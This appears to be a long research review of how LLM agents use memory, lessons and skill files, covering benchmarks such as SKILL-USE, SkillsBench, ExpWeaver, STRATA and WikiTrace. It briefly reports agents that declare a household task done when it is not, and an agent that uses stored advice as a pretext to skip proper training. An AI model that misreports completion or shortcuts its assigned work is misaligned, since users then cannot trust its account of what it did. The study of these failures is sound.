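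Neither version of the APEX test showed a similar benefit, and agents given a corrected history or skill always did slightly worse than agents that started fresh. A likely reason is that the paired tasks in APEX have less in common than those in ThinkingBox. Zhang and Lin paired ThinkingBox tasks within the same family of workflows, and many of these share a rule that the agent must open a ticket, do the work and then close the ticket. When agents received the full history, correcting it cut violations of ticket rules from 55 to 2. APEX pairs share a setting but often involve different kinds of work, so a choice that was right for the first task can be wrong for the second. In one case, the agent with the corrected skill repeated the full-year discounting from an earlier valuation, although the new request specified mid-year discounting.

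The feedback also makes the ThinkingBox gain larger than an ordinary user might see. The simulated user could see the differences that the checker found and described them in plain language. A corrected attempt could therefore reveal a requirement that the agent wouldn't have discovered alone, and the next task often had the same requirement. Each condition had only one run per task, and the evidence is weaker when the analysis treats task families, rather than individual tasks, as independent. Removing any single family doesn't change the direction of the result.

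Zhang and Lin also tested how much detail to keep from a successful repair. They gave agents either a short summary of the result or the same summary with the actions from the accepted attempt. Adding the actions raised successes from 56 to 67 on ThinkingBox, from 40 to 44 on APEX with files, and from 40 to 52 on APEX without them. In two ThinkingBox cases, the summary included the type to set on a ticket, but the agent set it only when it could also see the actions. This supports Lei and colleagues' conclusion that reducing experience to general advice loses some of its value. On APEX without files, though, the version with actions beat a fresh start by only 5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

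## Whether the model finds, follows and needs the guidance

A document can raise a model's score even if the model doesn't use its content. The placebo in VibeMemBench checked for this. Experimenters can learn more by changing a document in several specific ways and rerunning the same tasks.

| Change to the document | What stays the same | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole passage | Nothing | The passage helped, through its content or its mere presence |
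| Delete the text under the heading | The heading | The text helped, through its meaning or its length |
| Replace the text with symbols | The layout | Readable content helped |
| Swap in text from another task | Layout and ordinary language | Relevance to the task helped |
| Shuffle the steps | The wording of each step | The order helped |
| Corrupt some details | Most of the text | Those details helped, or the errors misled the model |
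| Delete every mention of one technique | All other advice | The model got that technique from the document |

Each change should also be compared with giving the model no document. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of tasks without a document and 60% with a set of lessons. If it still succeeds on 60% when symbols replace the lessons, the meaning of the lessons explains none of the gain. If its success rate drops to 50%, their meaning explains all of the gain. If false lessons reduce the rate to 40%, the model is clearly responding to the text, but the 20-point fall from 60% combines the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice.

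An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may already do what it recommends. The text can also change the model's actions without changing the score. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) inserts helpful, conflicting or control passages at different points in a task and checks whether each passage changes the agent's action, whether the change lasts, and whether the agent recovers from a harmful change.

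Deleting one technique from an agent's memory files gives the most specific evidence. The agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) kept these files during 30 hours in a simulated world. The world starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but an agent can make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two. Its scores on three other goals didn't change. The agent was evidently getting the technique from its files and didn't rediscover it during the one-hour test runs.

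### Raw trajectories and condensed lessons

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) applies most of these changes to both raw experience, which consists of trajectories from similar tasks, and condensed experience, which consists of lessons distilled from those trajectories. In this study, an agent is faithful to its experience if changing the experience changes its behaviour.

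The tests covered four systems: ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank, and G-Memory, which provides a shared memory for teams of agents. The main and additional experiments used 13 models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2. The nine main benchmarks included household tasks, websites, mathematics and factual questions. The researchers emptied, shuffled or swapped the trajectories. They emptied or corrupted the lessons, or replaced them with symbols or generic statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."

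Changing the trajectories often had a large effect. With Qwen3-235B-A22B, G-Memory solved 78.4% of ALFWorld's 134 household tasks. Replacing its curated trajectories with irrelevant ones lowered this to 47.8%, while replacing the condensed lessons with symbols left it at 77.6%, a loss of one task. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in trajectories the agents had collected themselves lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ExpeL, altering the lessons changed the score on factual questions from 53% to between 47% and 56%, a range that chance could explain with only 100 questions.

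ReasoningBank is the most informative case because it gives the agent lessons without any trajectories. Removing the lessons lowered success in all four parts of WebArena, but replacing them with corrupted, irrelevant or meaningless text left success about the same. The original ReasoningBank study had no such placebo test. The result suggests that much of the benefit came from something other than the lessons' meaning, perhaps the instruction to discuss each item, if the new study kept it. Corrupting the strategy genes had a less uniform effect, since a wrong algorithm lowered the stronger Gemini model's score but barely changed the weaker one's.

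The contrast between trajectories and lessons is partly due to how the researchers altered them. In the published example of a corrupted lesson, a few words are missing but the advice is still readable. The advice is to refine a search that returns unrelated results, which a capable model would probably do anyway. Trajectories show the agent a valid sequence of actions as well as a strategy that worked. The shuffled example begins with the message that the answer is correct, followed by the action that submitted it. An agent that copied this order could do worse than one with no example, so the drop may include harm from the shuffling.

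Written notes can substantially improve an agent's success when they contain information it has lost. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested agents trained to save notes during long tasks. When the harness first replaced the context, the experimenters split each run into copies with intact notes, blank notes or notes from another task. Success fell by an average of 14.1 points with blank notes and 11.5 with another task's notes. The intact notes recorded the agent's work on the same task, so the result doesn't show that agents use general lessons on new tasks. The training may also have made the agents rely on their notes more than an ordinary model would.

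### Why the lessons may have little effect

One explanation in the faithfulness study is that condensed lessons are often too vague or don't fit the situation. The researchers looked at WebArena tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on shopping tasks, they attributed 45.2% of these failures to distraction from the goal, 32.3% to wrong assumptions about the website, and 22.6% to premature conclusions.

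In these failures, the lessons changed what the agents did, which is evidence against the idea that agents ignore them. In one case, a user asked how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent decided not to open the order's details, following a stored lesson against doing so when the total was visible. The published label for this case is doubtful, however. The agent without lessons was labelled successful for giving the total for order 170, but another example in the paper dates that order to May 2023, not 2022.

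A second explanation is that models give more weight to the attempt in progress than to stored advice. The researchers estimated the influence of each part of the prompt from gradients, which measure how much small changes in the numbers representing each token would affect the prediction. Lessons had little influence, trajectories had more, and the current attempt dominated in the model's later layers. However, the measurement covers only the prompt just before the final action, when advice on how to start a task may already have had its effect. Deleting the lessons also raised the influence score of the empty slot they left, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the content is useful.

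The third explanation is that models can sometimes answer well enough without the experience. On two sets of multi-step factual questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62% and 48% with ExpeL's original experience, and 63–65% and 43–47% after the various changes to trajectories or lessons. Because changing even the trajectories made so little difference, the test can't show whether the model fails to use the lessons in particular.

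### Opening a skill and carrying it out

Agents that load skills on demand can fail by not opening a skill, or by opening it but not following it. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures these two failures separately. The study paired 79 skills with 177 tasks and ran eight models in both Claude Code and Codex.

Trigger is 1 if the agent opens the relevant skill and 0 otherwise. Compliance is the weighted share of the skill's required steps that it carries out, and Boundary is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that it respects. The overall score is:

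SU = Trigger × (0.7 × Compliance + 0.3 × Boundary)

An agent that opens the skill, meets 60% of its requirements and respects 70% of its prohibitions scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63. If it never opens the skill, it scores 0 even if it does everything right. GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the best average, 0.613.

In this table, compliance covers only the runs in which the agent opened the skill.

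| Model | Opened, Claude Code (%) | Compliance, Claude Code (%) | Opened, Codex (%) | Compliance, Codex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2 | 62.5 | 96.6 | 49.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6 | 60.6 | 83.6 | 62.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0 | 63.8 | 88.1 | 62.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3 | 59.2 | 86.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6 | 59.0 | 68.4 | 30.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.7 | 57.6 | 70.6 | 52.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4 | 63.8 | 70.6 | 59.9 |
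| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 | 57.1 |

In Claude Code, the models differ mainly in how often they open the skill. GLM-5.1 opened it on only a third of tasks, but then followed it as closely as Claude Opus 4.8 did. The weaker models opened skills much more often in Codex than in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 opened them equally often in both but followed them less closely in Codex. These problems need different remedies, such as a clearer description for GLM-5.1 in Claude Code and a simpler procedure for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

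Compliance also overstates how much of the behaviour comes from the skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compliance in Claude Code was 58.8% when it opened the skill and 43.9% across all runs. If c is its compliance in the other runs, then:

0.439 = 0.324 × 0.588 + 0.676 × c, so c ≈ 0.37

DeepSeek therefore met about 37% of the requirements without reading them, even though Han and colleagues had tried to exclude any that a strong model would meet unaided. The tasks where it didn't read the skill may have been easier, so the gap between 37% and 59% only roughly measures how much reading the skill helps.

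Putting the full skill in the context from the start raised scores in Codex, mostly for models that had often failed to open it. On tasks where a model used the skill in both setups, its scores were similar. In Claude Code, adding nine unrelated skills to the library made models miss the relevant one more often, but going from 10 skills to 30 made little further difference. Models rarely chose the wrong skill, and when they missed the relevant one, they had usually opened none.

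Opening skills readily also has a drawback. On 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but didn't require its procedure, the models with the best overall scores tended to be worse at leaving the skill alone. This comparison included only six models, and their results differed on just nine of the tasks.

Han and colleagues also compared 779 runs in which the agent opened the skill to matched runs of the same model and task without a skill library. Task completion was lower with the skill when SU was below about 0.5 and higher when SU was above that. They conclude that following part of a procedure is worse than having none. The pattern could also arise if skills had no effect. A run that goes badly for any reason will tend to have both a low SU and a low completion score, while its matched run will usually be closer to average.

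### Whether finding the skill is the bottleneck

SkillsBench seems to support the opposite view. Li and colleagues conclude that discovery is "usually not the bottleneck", since many failures occurred after the agent had opened one of the task's skills. Across the 18 combinations of model and harness they tested, agents opened one of these skills in 46.4% to 99.2% of runs. GPT-5.5 in Codex had the highest rate and still failed about a third of the time, so better discovery could hardly improve its results.

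With other combinations, the model often failed to open a skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands opened one in only 141 of 261 runs. It passed 68.7% of those runs and about 34% of the rest, which was almost exactly its pass rate without skills. In Gemini CLI, the same model opened a skill in 90.4% of runs. Missed skills probably explain much of its 8-point deficit in OpenHands, though the agent may have been more likely to open skills on tasks where they were useful.

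Across all 18 combinations, agents opened a skill in about 73% of runs. The published rates imply that they had opened one in roughly two-thirds of the failed runs. This supports Li and colleagues' conclusion for most failures, but in the remaining third the agent never read the advice.

Individual models also get different results on the two benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code opened the skill in 68.2% of runs on SkillsBench and 96.6% on SKILL-USE. Discovery must therefore depend on the tasks and the skill descriptions as well as on the model and harness. A developer can't assume that an agent will open skills from a different library at the rate measured on one benchmark.

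*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test. Each agent will attempt the same tasks with no skill, with a skill that a person has chosen, and with a library of skills from which it must choose. The difference between the first two conditions measures the value of the chosen skill, and the difference between the last two measures what the agent loses by having to find it. The test also turns memory of earlier successes on and off, because that memory might supply the same procedure as a skill. The test has four tasks so far, and the evaluation is still in progress.

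### Where in a trajectory a skill has its effect

Once a skill is in the context, it may change only a few of the model's decisions. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Soft Skill Adaptation via Behavioral Localization in Tool-Using Agents*, looked for these decisions in 61 successful spreadsheet trajectories written by GPT-5.5. They gave another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each trajectory up to a given position and recorded the probability it assigned to the next token, with and without the skill. The gain at position t is:

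Gₜ = log p(next token | with skill) − log p(next token | without skill)

In an invented example based on the earlier spectroscopy task, the successful program contains the call `find_peaks(signal, distance=10/0.5)`, which converts 10 nanometres to 20 samples. The call is ten tokens long. After the `10`, the model predicts a closing bracket without the skill and a division sign with it.

| Tokens | Probability without the skill | Probability with the skill | Gain per token |
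|---|---|---|---|
| / | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.77 |
| signal, distance, 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| find_peaks, 10 | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| The brackets, comma and equals sign | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The positive gains add up to about 2.84, and the division sign contributes 2.77 of that, so one position out of ten accounts for about 98% of the total. In the real trajectories, the top 10% of positions accounted for 96.12%.

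Some of this concentration comes from the method. Once the model has received the division sign, 0.5 is an obvious continuation with or without the skill, so the calculation attributes almost none of this prediction to the skill. Most tokens in a program are also easy to predict from the preceding ones. Any document that changes the model's predictions might show a similar pattern, but Jiang and Wang didn't repeat the calculation with placebo text. Their figure also comes only from one model's successful trajectories on one benchmark.

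They tested whether the selected positions were useful by training a soft prompt, a set of eight learned vectors that replaces the written skill while the model stays fixed. They ranked positions by the gain multiplied by a measure of how much the whole probability distribution had changed. On 280 spreadsheet tasks, the model solved 97 without a skill, 118 with the written skill, and 85 with a soft prompt trained on whole trajectories. It solved 103 when the soft prompt's training focused on the top 10% of positions.

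Focusing on a few positions therefore worked better than copying everything, but it recovered only 6 of the 21 extra successes that the written skill produced. The soft prompt may be too small to hold the rest. Whatever the reason, recovering 96% of the gain in log-probability doesn't bring an equal share of the benefit on tasks.

### Consulting experience during the task

If a document matters at only a few decisions, an agent might do better to consult it at those points. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), largely the same team that ran the faithfulness study, tested this in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* with a method called ExpWeaver. Before each action, the model reasons in writing and can add a marker to request past experience. The harness then searches the store using the current context and inserts the results before the model acts.

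ExpWeaver doesn't change how a system writes or stores its lessons. Zhao and colleagues tried it with four memory systems, including ReasoningBank, and seven models on household tasks, online shopping and factual questions. In nearly all settings, ExpWeaver did better than loading experience only at the start or at every step.

They then tested whether the content and timing of the experience mattered. In one condition, the agent's requests returned nothing. In another, the harness inserted experience at random steps, about as often as the agent would have asked for it. The table gives the scores with ReasoningBank, in percent.

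| Model and benchmark | Experience on request | Requests return nothing | Experience at random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 73.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, WebShop | 59.7 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ALFWorld | 91.8 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, WebShop | 53.3 | 50.9 | 48.3 |

Withholding the experience lowered the score in all 12 such comparisons, by an average of 3.4 points. The comparisons covered two models, two memory systems and three benchmarks. This is some evidence that agents use the content of condensed lessons that they request, whereas the faithfulness study found that altering lessons ReasoningBank supplied automatically had little effect.

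Experience inserted at random steps did worse than no experience in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so badly timed advice can distract the model. But this doesn't prove that agents choose good times to ask for it. On ALFWorld with ReasoningBank, most requests came at the first step, which random insertion will often miss. Later requests often followed failed searches for an object, and tended to come when the model was spreading its probability over many possible next tokens, a sign of uncertainty. Moving only these later requests would test whether their timing matters.

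Models differed widely in how often they asked for guidance. With ReasoningBank on ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B averaged 2.17 requests per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.82, while GPT-5.2 made almost none on any of the three benchmarks in the published counts. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models need less guidance. But because GPT-5.2 made so few requests, using ExpWeaver was practically the same as working without experience. Any advantage it had over loading lessons at the start could have come from leaving the lessons out, but not from consulting them at better moments.

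## How past experience misleads an agent

An agent that finds a stored lesson and follows it can still do worse than an agent with no lessons. Average scores hide much of this, because guidance that fixes ten tasks and breaks eight raises the average as much as guidance that fixes two and breaks none. To find the cause, researchers take individual tasks that an agent solves without guidance but fails with it, and look for the point where the two attempts diverge. The cases below are task failures and don't cover unsafe conduct, which is a separate problem.

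### Copied answers and the errors in them

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store each finished task with a record of what they did, and retrieve the most similar tasks as worked examples. One agent answers questions about hospital records by writing code. For each new question, they computed two numbers. Input similarity compares the embedding a of the new question with the embedding b of the closest retrieved one:

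input similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Xiong and colleagues measured output similarity by using a plagiarism detector to compare the old and new programs. Output similarity rose with input similarity, and they found similar patterns, using other measures, for an agent that plans a car's path and one that identifies network attacks. They call this pattern experience-following.

The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents copied. Similar questions usually need similar code, so an agent that ignored its memory would show some of the same pattern. Most of the published curves are running averages, and both averages tend to rise as the memory fills up. The published formula for the driving agent compares the new path with the correct path instead of the retrieved one, so it would measure accuracy.

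In the driving tests, Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own stored paths in them with the correct ones. The agent succeeded more often with the correct paths from the start, and the gap widened during the run when it stored its attempts with a lenient filter or none at all. Only the stored answers differed, so the errors in them must have been lowering success. The widening gap suggests that the agent copies a flawed path, stores the result, and later copies that result.

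The table shows how often the agents succeeded, in percent, under four rules for adding memories. The model was GPT-4o-mini.

| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a model accepts | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

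Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, though on network attacks the difference was only about three tasks in 1,200. On hospital records, a crude filter that checked only whether the agent signalled that it had finished helped a great deal. On driving, filtering by the model's verdicts left the agent doing worse than it did with its starting examples alone. Unreliable feedback had a similar effect on ACE on FiNER. The strict filter stands in for a human reviewer, but it uses the correct answers, which an agent in real use rarely has.

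Deleting memories depends even more on good feedback. One rule deletes a record that the agent hasn't retrieved recently. Another deletes a record after at least five uses if the tasks that used it went badly on average. When results were judged against correct answers, the second rule raised success on hospital records from 38.9% to 42.7% and on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a model judged the results, the rule lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. Applying both rules with correct answers left 248 stored records instead of 1,012 and gave 42.9% success on hospital records. The published formula deletes a record only when both rules apply, but a memory this small suggests that either was enough. The second rule can also delete a good record that the agent happened to use on hard tasks.

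Distilled lessons also spread errors. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from ALFWorld, the household simulation, in which the agent must look at a vase under a desk lamp. Such tasks end only when the lamp is on and the agent is holding the object, but ExpeL had written a rule that the object could also be beside the lamp. With this rule in its context, the agent switched on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and declared the task done. Without memory, it had solved the same task in all three runs.

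Deleting a rule like this may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, note that the rule has already shaped some trajectories, and a model that distils those trajectories can write the same mistake into a new rule. They call this error reproduction. To look for it, they flagged a lesson if success was at least 5 percentage points lower in test runs that retrieved it than in those that didn't. In most of six settings, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 points. Error reproduction is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. A lesson about hard tasks will tend to be flagged whatever its quality, and its descendants will probably concern the same hard tasks. The paper also doesn't give the group sizes, so even the 55-point difference is hard to interpret.

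### Similar tasks that need different actions

A correct memory can mislead when the new task only looks like the old one. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, gave coding agents memories from other benchmarks than the one they were working on. The memories helped on average. With general insights, GPT-5-mini solved 56.0% of tasks within three attempts, averaged over six benchmarks, compared with 52.3% without memory. They then examined the tasks that the agent solved only without memory, and describe three categories of negative transfer:

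- **Domain-mismatched anchoring:** a memory with a superficial resemblance to the task leads the agent to make wrong assumptions.
- **False validation confidence:** the agent passes a remembered but superficial check and stops comparing its work with the actual requirements.
- **Misapplied best-practice transfer:** the agent applies a pattern that worked before, even though the new task calls for something else.

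In one case, the agent had to complete existing C++ files for a program that converts an age in seconds into years on each planet. It retrieved a workflow for creating a single file in the language R and followed the same file-writing pattern. It overwrote the C++ files without having checked their structure, and the attempt failed. In another case, the agent distorted a sound memory, which advised checking that data and model files exist before starting a resource-intensive experiment. The agent was supposed to improve a maze-navigation system, but it cited this advice as a reason to do one short trial run instead of training properly.

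Kim and colleagues don't report how many failures fell into each category. The categories also overlap. For example, the C++ case could belong to the first or the third.

More detailed memories were riskier. Raw trajectories raised the six-benchmark average only to 53.4%, and they lowered success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 31.5% to 27.0%. SkillEvolBench, by contrast, found that summaries of trajectories beat distilled skills. The two results are compatible because SkillEvolBench's tasks shared a procedure with the earlier tasks, so the details often still applied. An exact command from a different benchmark is much more likely to be wrong.

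Having a model select or rewrite the memories didn't solve the problem. On three of the benchmarks, the agent solved 58.4% of tasks without memory and 63.0% with plain similarity search. The rate fell to 59.8% when a model picked the three most helpful of 20 memories, and to 60.8% when a model rewrote the memories to suit the task.

*STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme case. In ScienceWorld, a simulator of elementary science experiments, a single wrong action, such as focusing on the wrong object, can end a task with a negative score. An agent without memory succeeded on a family of tasks about finding living things, but Hermes, an open-source agent framework with its own memory, scored −100 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. According to the paper, Hermes had retrieved concrete steps for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed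 them exactly.

Their own system, STRATA, tries to prevent this in two ways. The first is a similarity score that includes tags for the operation and the object:

score = 0.40 × content + 0.25 × goal + 0.30 × tags + 0.05 × shared words

Suppose the task is to cool tin and the memory holds a procedure for heating tin. The texts are nearly alike, so content and goal might each score 0.9 and shared words 0.5. The tags share one element (tin) out of three (tin, heat, cool), so they score 1/3. The weighted total is 0.36 + 0.225 + 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.71. With these invented numbers, the tags lower the score, but it remains well above STRATA's threshold of 0.35, so the agent could still receive the wrong procedure.

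The second measure, the contrast edge, applies to whatever the first measure lets through. It links procedures that perform opposite operations, so an agent that retrieves one also sees the other, with a warning not to confuse them. The table gives average scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Version | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 80.6 | 84.0 | 34.4 |
| STRATA without contrast edges | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
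| STRATA with edges placed by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| STRATA with edges placed by rule | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

Without the edges, STRATA's memory didn't help on ScienceWorld. The edges helped most in the two simulations where opposite operations are common and very little on websites, which supports the proposed explanation.

Two tasks could account for almost all of the 18-point improvement. ScienceWorld had only 23 tasks, so one task that goes from −100 to 100 raises the average by 200/23 ≈ 8.7 points. The rule also covers only two pairs of opposites, heat/cool and create/delete, which Zhu and colleagues supplied by hand. Neither pair obviously applies to finding living things, and the experiment compared STRATA with a reduced version of itself, so it doesn't show that contrast edges would have prevented Hermes's failure. In three tasks designed as traps, STRATA delivered the warning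 every time, but success still depended on whether the model followed it.

### Beliefs that were true on an earlier level

Sometimes a fact about a task changes while the task looks the same. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) studied this through an agent's own files in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules by playing. Each game has several levels, and a rule that works on one may fail on the next. The agent kept its knowledge in Python scripts and text notes, while the harness separately logged every action and observation.

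In the game m0r0, the agent moves two markers with a mirrored control. The action that brings them together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5, and the direction flips again on level 6. Three runs with Claude Opus 5 reached level 5, and all three assumed the level 4 direction still applied. Checking this belief against the level 4 log could not have exposed the mistake, because the belief was true on level 4.

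Two of the runs then turned the direction into a parameter, for example with `def solve(polarity, ...)`. On level 6, they tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. The third run kept the direction as a fixed value and edited it. The new value solved level 5 but failed on level 6, where the run had to restore the original.

The parameter worked because it separated what is true throughout the game from what changes between levels. A script with a fixed direction still runs on levels where that direction is wrong, but a function that requires the direction won't run until the agent supplies one, so the agent has to choose again on each level. The edit in the third run only replaced a fact about one level with a fact about another.

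The same idea applies to written guidance. In the spectroscopy example, "set the distance to 20" is right only for an instrument that takes a reading every 0.5 nanometres, while "divide the distance by the sampling interval" works for any instrument. In their notes on m0r0, however, the agents restated the direction as a fact under each level's heading, and none of them recorded that it had to be checked again.

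Agents sometimes rewrite a note in a worse form. In another game, a Qwen model first wrote the step size as a parameter, then replaced it with a table of fixed values on the next level. The notes also accumulated contradictions. In one file, an Opus 5 agent described the player as two cells wide, wrongly "corrected" this to one cell, and went back to two cells 80 actions later. The wrong entry stayed in the file with nothing to mark it as withdrawn. The agent could recover because the log still held the evidence.

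Wu and colleagues say the most damaging error they found was carrying a fixed value into a new level. It must have done little harm in m0r0, though, because the run that failed twice still cleared all 183 levels across the benchmark's 25 public games. That run scored 99.95% for efficient play, while the two runs that used a parameter scored 98.33% and 96.87%. The runs also differed in their prompts and settings, so these scores aren't evidence against using a parameter, but they show that a clear example of an error can come from a run that the error barely affected.

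### Too many lessons, and lessons that forbid too much

Keeping more lessons gives an agent more to choose from, but also more to be distracted by. Wang and colleagues, the team behind *More Memory, Worse Agents*, had three models learn over ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then tested them on held-out tasks with the memory frozen. The benchmarks were ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are average success rates over the nine combinations of model and benchmark:

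| What the agent has in memory | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6 |
| Distilled lessons | 49.0 |
| Trajectories and distilled lessons | 49.3 |
| Trajectories | 53.5 |
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance written when useful | 59.9 |

The title overstates these results, since every kind of memory beat having none on average. But adding lessons to the trajectories lowered success in seven of the nine combinations, compared with using trajectories alone. The lessons and trajectories had to fit within the same context budget, so the lessons may have done harm by displacing useful examples.

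A few combinations scored lower than the agent without memory. ExpeL lowered Llama-4-Scout's success on ALFWorld from 29.3% to 7.2%. On ScienceWorld, the same model scored 9.4% without memory and 7.2% with both trajectories and lessons. With both, it made only 1.15 model calls per task, compared with 5.25 with trajectories alone, so it was probably ending its attempts almost immediately rather than following bad advice.

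The strongest evidence against keeping lessons comes from a comparison in which an agent wrote guidance for each task, then either discarded it or stored it for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Discarded (%) | Stored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

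Storing the guidance hurt performance in all four cases, and much more with the weaker model. This is consistent with SkillTTA, where temporary documents worked well. The comparison doesn't show whether the stored guidance was wrong, didn't suit later tasks, or took up attention.

Lessons from failures can rule out too much. The system that writes temporary guidance reads up to five failed trajectories, plus a successful one for contrast if it has one, and can produce avoidance rules of the form "do NOT do X because Y". In a constructed example, the agent has to heat an egg, and an earlier attempt at a similar task ran out of steps while searching cupboards for the microwave. The resulting rule is not to search cabinets or drawers for the microwave, because the opening description already lists it. That is good advice for this task, but if a later summary shortened it to "do not search cabinets",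 it would mislead an agent whose missing object was in a cabinet.

Wang and colleagues tested avoidance rules as the only form of guidance for Qwen3-Coder-Next and found that other forms worked better on both benchmarks. Plans drawn from successful trajectories worked best on ALFWorld, and action patterns copied from successes worked best on WebShop. A selector that chose the form of guidance for each task did better than any single form. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, it chose avoidance rules for 14% to 29% of tasks. Warnings therefore seem useful for some tasks, but they don't seem to replace procedures well.

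Lee and colleagues found a case of overcorrection in PlanCraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks. A lesson from a failed run prohibited a procedure that works, while a lesson from a successful run recommended it. An agent that could see only these two lessons followed the prohibition and failed.

### Keeping lessons linked to their evidence

The agent in the PlanCraft case had no way to tell which lesson was right. Lee and colleagues address this problem with WikiTrace, a memory system that links each lesson to the full trajectory of the run it came from and to a short account of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons in its context and is prompted to open a lesson's source when the lesson lacks a detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, or whenever an action fails. In the PlanCraft case, an agent with these links opened the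 successful run, saw that the procedure worked, and solved the task.

The links would also help with the lamp rule. One of the trajectories ExpeL used to write the rule contains evidence against it. In that trajectory, the lamp was on from turn 4 with a pencil beside it, but the task didn't end until turn 8, when the agent picked up the pencil.

Lee and colleagues tested this on eight sets of tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 81.7 with ReasoningBank, 87.0 with WikiTrace's lessons but no links, and 90.2 with the full system. They also measured help and harm separately. They ran each task three times without memory and took the majority result as the reference:

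gain = share of runs with memory that succeed, on tasks the agent usually fails without it

regression = share of runs with memory that fail, on tasks the agent usually solves without it

Regression was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. Gain was about 8 percentage points higher with the links.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the source runs, but the full system also told the agent to check the lessons. Even in runs where the agent never opened a source, the full system scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the lessons alone on the three text simulations. In those runs, the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the instruction itself. Giving an agent the same instruction without the files would test this.

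In WikiTrace, lessons from failed runs alone led to higher scores on PlanCraft and ScienceWorld than lessons from successful runs alone, and lessons from both did best. But in the study by Jiang and colleagues, skills written only from failures led to lower scores than having no skills. The difference may be partly because WikiTrace keeps each lesson separate, records when it applies and labels it with the outcome of its source run, so the agent doesn't have to treat a guess as an instruction.

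Lessons from failed runs helped, but they also did more harm. Without links, regression was highest when all the lessons came from failed runs, at 9.3% on PlanCraft and 9.4% on ScienceWorld. With links, those rates were 7.1% and 8.9%, though the ScienceWorld difference is too small to mean much.

WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as the lessons alone. It also puts every lesson into the first message, which won't work for a very large memory. The links to sources don't protect an agent that trusts a wrong lesson without opening its source.

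### What failure traces can show

To find out why memory makes agents fail tasks they could otherwise solve, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures from five memory systems, all on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A model compared each failed run with a successful one, found the first turn where a difference between them led to the failure, and chose a cause.

| Cause | Failures | Share (%) |
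|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | 20 |
| The agent misread or misused a sound lesson | 45 | 13 |
| The agent applied a sound lesson outside its scope | 41 | 12 |
| The agent followed a sound lesson and missed a better one | 28 | 8 |
| No link to memory | 171 | 48 |

Traces like these are useful for finding why an agent failed and what might fix it. Wrong lessons accounted for 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only 2 of the 68 from Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from successful runs. Checking lessons better would probably help ExpeL more, while Agent Workflow Memory needs to match routines to tasks better.

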